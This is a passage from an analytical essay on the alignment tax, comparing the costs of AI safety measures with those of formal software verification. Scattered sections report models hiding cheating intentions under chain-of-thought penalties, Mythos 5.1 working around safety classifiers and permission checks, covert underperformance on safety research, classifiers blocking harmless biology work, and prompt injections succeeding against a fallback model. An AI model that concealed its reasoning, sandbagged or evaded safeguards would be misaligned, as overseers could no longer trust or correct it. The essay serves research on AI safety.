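InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a broader study of this method by Lin and colleagues, who found that performance fell in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested, merging models from before and after the training, still left a slight loss.

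Recent work is mostly about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to reason can undo some of its earlier safety training, and restoring that training can make the model worse at reasoning.

*Safety Tax* (2025) measured this loss in two open models, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and one called LIMO. Training them on examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests lowered their accuracy on reasoning tests by 15.16 and 14.64 points. The researchers also tried SafeChain, a set of safety examples written by another DeepSeek model. They thought SafeChain might do less damage to the DeepSeek model because the examples resembled that model's own reasoning, but it also did less to stop that model's harmful answers.

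To express such a loss as a percentage with Leike's formula, we need to know how much extra computing would make up for it. Suppose a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 65%, and a checker can tell which answers are wrong. If a second attempt also succeeds 65% of the time, the model has to retry 23% of the tasks to regain the 15 points, so the tax is 23%. This estimate is optimistic, because problems the model has already failed are probably harder than average. Without a checker, the tax could be much higher.

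Several newer methods aim to reduce the loss. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples, so that training doesn't pull it toward another model's style of reasoning. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, this made the model safer than a common form of reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. The result compares two kinds of safety training, so it doesn't show that the tax was zero. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples with verifiable rewards. Other researchers freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or keep the reasoning in the safety examples short.

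The losses of about 15 points therefore seem to come more from a crude method than from safety itself. They also come from adding safety after the reasoning training was finished, an order of work that Solcept found expensive in ordinary software. The experiments don't show how large the loss would be if a company trained a model for both safety and reasoning from the start.

### What filters and readable reasoning cost

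Companies also put filters around a model after training it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes separate AI models, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block those that seem dangerous. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help) from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If we ignore the added refusals, the tax is 23.7% by Leike's formula.

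According to Anthropic, its next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), needs about 1% more computing and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Most of the reduction in computing came from running a light check on every exchange and a heavier one only on suspicious exchanges. This is the same idea as switching off a browser's JIT compiler only on unfamiliar sites.

Developers can also monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought, provided that it stays readable and honest. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalizing a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With too much of this training, the model hid its intentions and went on cheating. They concluded that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by giving up such training and whatever improvement it would have brought.

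*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), also from OpenAI, describes another tradeoff. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and is about as capable. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor but takes more computing in total.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its most capable models in two forms, Claude Fable for everyone and Claude Mythos for vetted users only. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one of its classifiers blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model answers instead. Outside developers who use Fable in their own programs have to set up this fallback themselves, or the user gets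 no answer.

Anthropic has published scores for both forms on a few tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 difficult technical tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands, and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from scientific research. The figures for versions 5 and 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and those for 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Version | Test | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
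|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (June 2026) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| 5.1 (September 2026) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |
| 5.2 (November 2026) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 |

The 5.1-point gap is only about twice what we would expect from chance variation between two such scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise" cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The blogger points out that the benchmark's main subjects include physics simulation, formal proofs and programming for graphics chips, but not hacking. If so, most of the interventions were mistakes.

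The gap of 0.7 points in November is too small to distinguish from zero. It doesn't show that the tax fell, because it comes from a different test. These pairs also aren't typical of everything people might want from the model. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic's November table gives only Mythos's scores. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks in June, with the fallback turned off, the classifiers prevented it from making any progress, so the performance tax on those tasks was 100%, as Anthropic intended.

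How often the safeguards intervene depends on what people ask. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said they intervened in less than 5% of sessions and that the model performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from outside testers, who found much higher rates on their own tests.

| Who measured Fable 5 | What they counted | Refused or passed to a weaker model |
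|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Less than 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its general index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 twice, once with the older model answering whatever Fable refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, because the older model had correctly answered almost 38% of the questions after Fable refused them. A tax that averages a fraction of a point can therefore be very large for people who work in some fields.

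Better classifiers can reduce this kind of tax, but extra computing can't, because Fable will refuse the same request however many times it tries. At its launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Anthropic's coding agent to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than on Fable 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% in early testing. If the two cybersecurity reductions are comparable, about a sixth of the original interventions remain.

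Part of the September reduction came from a policy change by Anthropic that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. A company can always reduce the tax by blocking fewer kinds of request, so a lower intervention rate doesn't by itself show that the classifiers became more accurate. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1.

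The fallback spares users an outright refusal, but it also makes the system less safe. The older model is easier to attack. In one test of Fable 5.1 that paddo described, attackers hid instructions in material the model was working on. The older model handled 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it rather than Fable, which answered 2,826 requests itself. Anthropic also found that Fable with its fallback was slightly less aligned overall than Mythos alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

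Fable and Mythos have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so both have had the same alignment training. Comparing them can therefore show how much performance is lost to the safeguards, but not how much is lost to the training. To measure the effect of the training, Anthropic would need to compare Mythos with a version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic makes such "helpful-only" versions to test for dangerous abilities, but it wrote in its report on Mythos 5 that it had not directly compared the two versions, although it expected their abilities in risky areas to be broadly similar.

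### Development effort

Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, counting researchers' work, computing, and hiring and managing the people who rated answers. He thought most of this cost didn't depend on the size of the model. If so, aligning a model that cost ten times as much to develop would take the same effort, and the share would drop to 0.5–2%. Verified software seems to work the opposite way, because proof effort grows faster than the size of what a team sets out to prove. Leike added that companies do spend more on aligning larger models, because a bigger investment justifies a bigger team.

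Companies have disclosed only part of the effort that went into safety work on recent models. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and they spent more than 1,000 hours looking. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defense against a crop disease, which comes to 192 hours of work if all twelve took part throughout. Together, these two tests took about two-thirds of a person-year. In other trials, 15 people in five teams planned a biological attack on paper, and ten chemists did the same for chemical weapons. Anthropic did most of its testing with its own staff.

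We can't calculate safety work's share of the development budget from any of this without knowing how many people worked on alignment and safeguards and how much computing they used. Anthropic's launch announcements for Fable 5 and 5.1 don't include these figures, so the most useful number here is still a rough guess about a model from the early 2020s.

Even with complete accounts, some work would be hard to classify. Time spent looking for jailbreaks is clearly safety work, but training a model to stop reporting unfinished tasks as finished is both alignment work and ordinary product development. LOCK's managers could separate formal assurance from other work only because they had set up more than 300 task categories before the work began.

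### Delay

Aligning InstructGPT took nine months at first and later took three. The work involved many steps, most of which couldn't start until the previous one was finished. The team collected prompts and examples of good answers, trained the model on them, and had people compare its new answers. The team then trained a second model to predict those people's preferences, used it to train the first model further, and evaluated the result. Each step needed some debugging.

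The release of Fable 5 provides a more recent estimate. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations that defend important software, and held it back from everyone else until it had stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Fable 5, the public version, followed less than three months later. Not all of that time was a tax, because Anthropic was also doing ordinary development. Fable 5 is based on a newer model than Mythos Preview and is less than half the price.

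Anthropic released Fable 5 with broad classifiers, accepting a higher performance tax in return for a shorter delay. It estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards, which would refuse fewer harmless requests, would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". The improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, which suggests a delay of up to two months for that improvement alone. Anthropic also had to suspend access to the model for part of that time.

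Three months is far less than the two years in Yudkowsky's proposition, but AI models now improve quickly. Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later. A company that delayed a model by three months for safety would therefore be about one version behind an equally capable competitor that didn't.

For the later versions, Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on the same day, so their release dates don't show any delay. The training data for version 5.1 runs to June 2026 and the model came out on 1 September, so any training or testing after the last of that data took at most three months. This figure doesn't include any alignment work the company did earlier or in parallel.

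### The case for a negative tax

In some comparisons the aligned model is the better product. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, which had only learned to continue text. Leike thought they would probably still have preferred it even if OpenAI had used much more computing to produce the base models' answers. Raters also preferred a small InstructGPT model to GPT-3, even though the InstructGPT model had less than 1% as many parameters. The computing a model needs per word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so by Leike's formula the tax was about −99%.

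Leike also mentions studies in which alignment training raised a model's scores on several standard tests. Some definitions of the tax leave out such gains. *SAVeR$^2$*, for instance, defines the safety tax as the loss in reasoning performance and sets it to zero if performance stays the same or improves.

Customers still benefit from alignment training in 2026. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. Anyone who lets an agent work alone for hours would pay for these improvements. Nobody would want to buy the same model without alignment training, so that version is a poor baseline for measuring the alignment tax.

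The argument works best for training that makes a model do what its user wants, and less well for training that makes a model refuse or for filters that stop a biologist from getting help. Leike pointed out that the customer preferences didn't account for content restrictions and other safety measures, which could carry their own tax. Christiano's definition also excludes work that only makes a system more competent, and much of what customers liked about InstructGPT could come from such work.

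A fairer baseline would be a model with all the training that makes it useful and none of the training that only makes it safe. The helpful-only versions come close to this, so a published comparison between them and the finished models would be valuable. The measured cost of safety training could still be negative if, for example, training a model to be honest about its mistakes made it better at correcting them.

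### Present methods and more capable models

These measurements all cover methods that developers already use, which don't provide the assurance needed for a far more capable model. Anthropic writes that completely preventing universal jailbreaks (tricks that work on almost any forbidden request) is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough to detect in time. That may be sufficient against people who misuse a model, but it would be a much weaker defense against a model that was itself trying to get around its safeguards.

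Small signs of this problem have already appeared. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1 before its release, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. As far as Anthropic could tell, the model was trying to finish its users' tasks and had no aims of its own. But it was among the best models the company had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. With this release, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

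The tax on existing methods may also rise as models improve. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that they would block more harmless work. Leike expected a larger change once models do work that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then need AI systems to help judge the answers, because human ratings would no longer be enough. The tools for doing that well were still in development when he wrote, so his estimates for InstructGPT don't include them.

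## What in an AI system could be specified and proved

The software ratios measure the cost of proving that a program has a stated property. They can help predict the alignment tax only if AI systems also have properties that someone can state precisely and prove. Such properties could concern the ordinary software around a model, the model's individual outputs, the trained network itself, or the effects of the model's actions on the world. The ratios apply almost directly to the surrounding software and hardly at all to effects on the world.

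### The software around the model

An AI agent runs inside ordinary programs. A sandbox limits which files and machines the agent can reach, and an access-control system decides which requests to accept. Engineers can specify both. A sandbox's specification might require that, whatever the agent tries, every file it changes is in its own folder and every message it sends goes to an address on an approved list. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of requiring that no one can get into a computer without valid credentials. They consider this quite easy to specify, although people keep finding security flaws in basic login software.

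Such a specification doesn't mention the agent's goals or intelligence, so a proof of it holds for any model run inside. The trusted base still matters, because a very capable agent could look for hardware faults or timing signals that the proof doesn't cover.

The software ratios fit here because a sandbox is software. The seL4 team proved that no program can change data without permission long before anyone needed to contain an AI agent. A developer who wanted a verified sandbox could expect a multiplier something like seL4's or SafeJIT's, but it would apply only to the cost of the sandbox, not the model inside it.

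The main difficulty is size. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to keep customers' workloads in separate virtual machines, has about 50,000 lines of code, and KVM, the part of Linux it depends on, has about 150,000. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on securing critical software, applies the square law to such programs, starting from 20 person-years for seL4's 10,000 lines. By this estimate, verifying Firecracker by hand would take 500 person-years, or 50 if AI made the work ten times faster.

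The estimate is lower if based on the xv6 project, whose two researchers spent at most 0.56 person-years directing the agents that verified 6,657 lines. Scaling this to Firecracker's size gives about 32 person-years under the square law, or about 4 if engineers could split the program into independent parts. Verifying all 40 million lines of Linux by hand would take 128 million person-years, even from an optimistic starting figure for seL4, so a verified sandbox would have to use a much smaller kernel.

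The proofs also have to fit together, since a sandbox depends on a kernel, a compiler and a processor. Galois points out in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that the field has dozens of incompatible formal definitions of things like the C language, computer memory and concurrency. As a result, engineers often can't combine proofs from different tools.

Even a perfect sandbox can't ensure that the agent uses its access safely. In a LessWrong discussion of these proposals, a commenter imagines a program that sends someone else's database server a series of innocent-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. The sandbox might permit every request. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe all the systems the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has found.

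### Outputs with a proof attached

A developer can also leave the model unverified and require a proof for each thing it produces. Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof passes. The model that wrote the program doesn't have to be honest, because a false proof won't pass.

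SafeJIT is an output of this kind, so its multiplier of 10 to 40 is the closest ratio available. The increase would be smaller for a team that would otherwise pay someone to read all the code.

The ratio covers only outputs for which someone can write a specification, mainly programs, mathematics and hardware designs. If a user asks for medical advice or a marketing plan, there is no theorem to prove. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be harmful. For example, a program that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom could be proved correct.

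Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing programs, likes the idea of having AI write verified software, but in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that this could not replace work on AI safety. He doesn't expect explicit software to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would go on using unverified models for those. He also doesn't think developers could stay safe by releasing AI only as a tool that answers questions, because anyone could turn the tool into an agent by writing a simple loop to ask it what to do next and carry out the answer.

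### The trained network

A neural network has no readable steps that a proof can follow, only a large collection of numbers. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define it for a network that correctly puts an input x₀ in class c:

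for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the network also puts x in class c.

If x₀ is a picture of a cat, the network must still answer "cat" when someone changes each pixel by up to ε.

The simplest way to prove this is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. Its second layer adds these results to get 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a method that tracks only the ranges, and not the fact that both results came from the same inputs, gives a range of −4 to 4 for the sum. If the specification requires an output below 3, the network meets it, but the method can't prove that.

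These errors grow with each layer. Better methods keep track of how each value depends on the inputs, and when that isn't enough, they split the problem. Many networks use units that either pass a number on or replace it with zero. If the ranges don't show which a unit will do, the verifier considers both cases. With 20 undecided units, there could be about a million combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

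Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The organizers ran 13 verification tools, each on a single rented machine, with a six-hour limit for each set of problems. The problems included networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and several image classifiers, one of which, VGG16, has about 138 million weights. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The large penalty is necessary because these tools have a bigger trusted base than a proof assistant. Tools have to supply any counterexample they report, but they don't have to supply a proof that the organizers can check when they answer "proved".

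Rounding is a further problem, because verifiers usually reason about exact numbers while real networks round at every step. Earlier competitions allowed for this with a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but a counterexample whose output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, and it doesn't count against a tool that gave the opposite answer. Hatfield-Dodds says that conclusions about a model are irrelevant if they treat its rounded numbers as exact.

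For language models, the sizes are much smaller. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for transformers, the kind of network behind language models, with 1,200 to 265,000 parameters. The largest took about 54 seconds per input. GPT-3, from 2020, is about 660,000 times as large. The paper also reports results for BERT-tiny, a language model of about 4 million parameters trained to rate film reviews. The method certified its output for 27 to 29 of 30 samples, but only for tiny changes to the numbers that encode the text. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer and they used it to measure memory.

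A guarantee that covers only near-copies of a few sentences is of little use, but a guarantee for all prompts has to cover an enormous number of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of exactly ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every prompt, so practical verification needs a set of inputs with structure it can exploit.

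The software ratios don't fit the trained network because they measure work on proofs about code. Network verification mostly uses computing time, and it proves robustness, a much weaker property that even a classifier labeling every picture a cat satisfies perfectly. The nearest thing to a measured tax here is lost accuracy. Developers can make guarantees easier to prove by training a network so that its output never changes sharply with its input. According to the same paper, this reduces what the network can do, and the guarantees are too weak to justify the loss.

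Tegmark and Omohundro accept that language models are probably too messy to verify. They expect powerful verified systems to be ordinary code, which AI would write directly or extract from a trained network. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. An automated method turned a network that had learned to add numbers into Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has an obvious specification, unlike most of what a language model has learned.

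### Guaranteed safe AI

What people most want to know about an advanced AI is whether its actions will hurt anyone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to answer with mathematical evidence. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
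- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a reliable limit on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI controls the heating of a chemical tank, and x is the difference between the actual temperature and the right one. In the world model, this controller halves the difference every minute. The specification requires that a difference that starts at 10 degrees or less never exceed 10 and eventually become negligible. To prove this, the verifier can use x², which falls to a quarter of its value each minute, so the difference keeps shrinking toward zero. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems, a Lyapunov function is hard to find but much easier to check, so an untrusted AI could search for one.

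The proof depends on the claim that the difference halves every minute, which could be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this uncertainty in the result. If the probability that the world model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is only about 37% for 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99.9% requires an error rate of one in a million.

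Engineers have built adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and some robots. People are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can create a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, and suggest that the verifier allow for every behavior in some broad set. This makes the proof safer but harder, because a plan has to work even if people do something unlikely.

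Writing the specification is a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens afterwards. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

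Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0, for none at all, to 7, for a complete account of everything people might want. Level 2, which they don't think is enough for a guarantee, is a set of rules in ordinary language that another AI interprets. The classifiers that Anthropic puts around its models fit that description. Level 3 is hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as "the robot never hits anything".

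The software ratios leave out most of this work. The seL4 team spent 0.5 of its 22.7 person-years on specifications, about 2%, because programmers already knew fairly well what a kernel should do. The team also assumed that the hardware worked as described, and it didn't have to model anything beyond the machine. A project that had to prove an AI's effects harmless would spend much of its time on the specification and the world model, and no software project has recorded how much effort those would take.

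### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest case for trying to prove AI systems safe. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and that checking a proof takes little computation. They think hostile AI systems would very likely find and exploit the remaining flaws in any system without a proof of safety. They want computer chips that won't run a program without a proof, and similar controls on other dangerous equipment. If terrorists used AI to design a virus and release it with drones, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they could operate. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to write the proofs soon, and it now does so for software.

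The critics mostly accept that AI will write proofs. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the proofs would be about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

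Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the synthesizer on the bench matches the one described in the proof, with no added parts or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it.

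Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time listing the possible threats and working out directly whether each could happen.

One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because the realistic proposals are narrower. For example, proving that a synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens requires a list of sequences, not a simulated body. This is a good defense of the narrow proposal, but Tegmark and Omohundro had also written that design software should release only designs that are provably safe for humans, so Dickson didn't invent the broad version.

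Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because an AI can carry out a dangerous plan by predicting its effects roughly and correcting mistakes along the way, but a verifier has to rule out every way a plan might cause harm, using a model that people can inspect.

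Omohundro replied to Dickson that nobody has to verify existing systems, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. The seL4 team did this when it changed its kernel to simplify the proof. When asked whether he wanted to prove that a brain-like AI would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focusing on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks with software without security holes, sound cryptography and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. His questioner agreed that this could usefully supplement alignment, but noted that an unaligned AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

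### ARIA changes direction

The main public attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has moved the same way. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The program set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check each action against a world model and a specification.

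In November 2025, ARIA canceled its plan to pay a team to develop specialized AI for its Safeguarded AI program. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million for that work went into tools that groups of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

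ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The software ratios apply to this kind of work. The program hasn't abandoned physical systems such as power grids, but ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems, and the program will end in 2027.

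Ammann doesn't present the tools as a substitute for alignment. She notes that as agents write more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully. How much AI can help people with this work also depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

### Alignment research has no proof checker

AI agents made proofs much cheaper, and they might do the same for alignment research. Their mistakes matter less in proofs, though, because a proof checker rejects bad work whoever produced it. Dalrymple points out that a checker is also harder to cheat during training than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case.

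Most alignment research has no such judge. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes models more honest, and honesty scores have gone up. The models may have become more honest, they may have learned to recognize the tests, or the agent may have made a mistake in its analysis. Running the same tests again can't distinguish honesty from test recognition. Someone who understands the subject has to examine the work, and even they may not be able to tell which explanation is right if the models are more capable than they are.

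The agent may also not be doing its best. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported in November 2026 that a model had done worse on some safety research without saying so. A supervisor would notice if an agent held back on a proof, because there would be no proof, but an agent that held back on an experiment could still hand in a plausible report.

Some alignment work is easier to judge. Agents can prove containment software correct, and they can search for jailbreaks, where a successful attack shows that a weakness exists. But a thousand failed attacks don't show that the next one will fail. A formal specification of aligned behavior would give researchers a standard they now lack, and AI could help to write one. Even so, "we need to know what we want", as the essay on cyber resilience observes about ordinary software.

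Research on making AI more capable is often easier to evaluate than alignment research, because a computer can measure whether a program runs faster or a model solves more problems. AI labor may therefore reduce the cost of building a capable system more than the cost of aligning it. An aligned system would then cost less in total, but the alignment tax would rise as a percentage. The same thing happened with verified software when agents reduced the cost of code faster than the cost of proofs.

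## Turning the software ratios into an estimate for advanced AI

No software project has had to align an advanced AI, but forecasters can often predict a new project from the record of similar ones. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, calls this reference class forecasting and divides it into three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
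2. Find out how those projects went, and how widely the results varied.
3. Place the new project within that range.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. Members of his team guessed that it would take between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

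### Yudkowsky's argument in steps

Yudkowsky's claim that an aligned AI will take at least 50% longer to build, or two years longer if that is less, depends on reasoning of this kind. He doesn't number his steps on Arbital, but they are roughly these:

1. Some projects strongly need safety, or reliability in a situation that no one can test beforehand, or one of several similar properties. Any one of these normally adds at least 50% to development time.
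2. An aligned advanced AI needs most of them, while a careless project can ignore them.
3. Intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it, so making the system smarter won't do the alignment work for free.
4. People tend to underestimate new AI problems. (In one well-known story, computer vision was a summer project for two undergraduates.)
5. The careful project should therefore expect to take at least 50% longer.

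He also argues that engineers who don't know which part of a system will fail have to strengthen every part. He expects a careful team to build a second AI to inspect the first, question the system at length before it acts, wait for people to approve major steps, and stop work whenever something surprising happens. Extra staff would do little to shorten several of these delays.

Yudkowsky lacks the record of results that Flyvbjerg's standard requires. He lists space probes, rockets and surgeons but gives no measured schedule for any of them. He also chose the comparisons himself, a practice he had criticized in an earlier essay, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. There he accepted that a student who always finishes homework a day before the deadline will probably do so again, because each new assignment is much like the earlier ones. He argued that self-improving AI has no such set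 of similar past cases. One person can compare it to failed prophecies of a new world, another to the invention of farming, and a third to the origin of life, and each comparison gives a different forecast. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". *Taboo “Outside View”*, a later LessWrong post, similarly objects to using the good reputation of reference class forecasting to support loose analogies.

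The essay doesn't refute his argument on Arbital, because he objected mainly to people using a comparison to end a discussion. But it does mean the 50% needs data behind it, and software provides only a little. Among verified systems with published records, only seL4 and SafeJIT allow a rough comparison of calendar time. The complete seL4 proof took 65% longer than the code, and SafeJIT took perhaps 10 to 40 times as long as an unverified engine. Both are above 50%, but two projects are far too few for Flyvbjerg's second step. He also warns that a suitable reference class is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record.

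### Which tax each ratio measures

We have many more records of effort than of time. The table matches them to Leike's three taxes.

| What people measured | Result, compared with the baseline | Closest alignment tax |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, with people writing the proofs (LOCK, seL4) | 1.26 to 10.3 times | Development |
| Effort for the most critical certified software | 1.26 to 8.3 times | Development |
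| Effort, with agents writing code and proofs (SafeJIT) | About 10 to 40 times | Development |
| Calendar time (seL4, SafeJIT) | 1.65 times; about 10 to 40 times | Time to deployment |
| Running time of verified or restricted software | About half to 10 times, or more | Performance |
| Work to update a proof after a change | From minutes to a person-year | Development, paid again for each new model |
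| Lines of proof per line of code | Up to about 240 | None |

Time spent on software verification corresponds only loosely to an alignment tax measured in time. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike measures time from when a pretrained model exists, while Yudkowsky compares whole projects. The seL4 verifiers began before there was any C code, so Leike's definition would leave out much of their work.

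Some parts of the alignment tax have no corresponding software ratio, including basic research and deciding and stating what an AI should do. The equivalent of the second was a tiny part of the seL4 project. For basic research, Leike suggests that we could count the whole alignment research community's effort as part of the development tax on AGI. The nearest equivalent for seL4 is the 9 person-years that went into its tools, but nobody counts the decades of research behind Isabelle as part of the project's effort.

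### From effort to time

To compare the effort ratios with Yudkowsky's claim, we have to convert effort into time. COCOMO II, the cost model from the USC Center for Software Engineering, has an equation for this:

months = 3.67 × (person-months)^F

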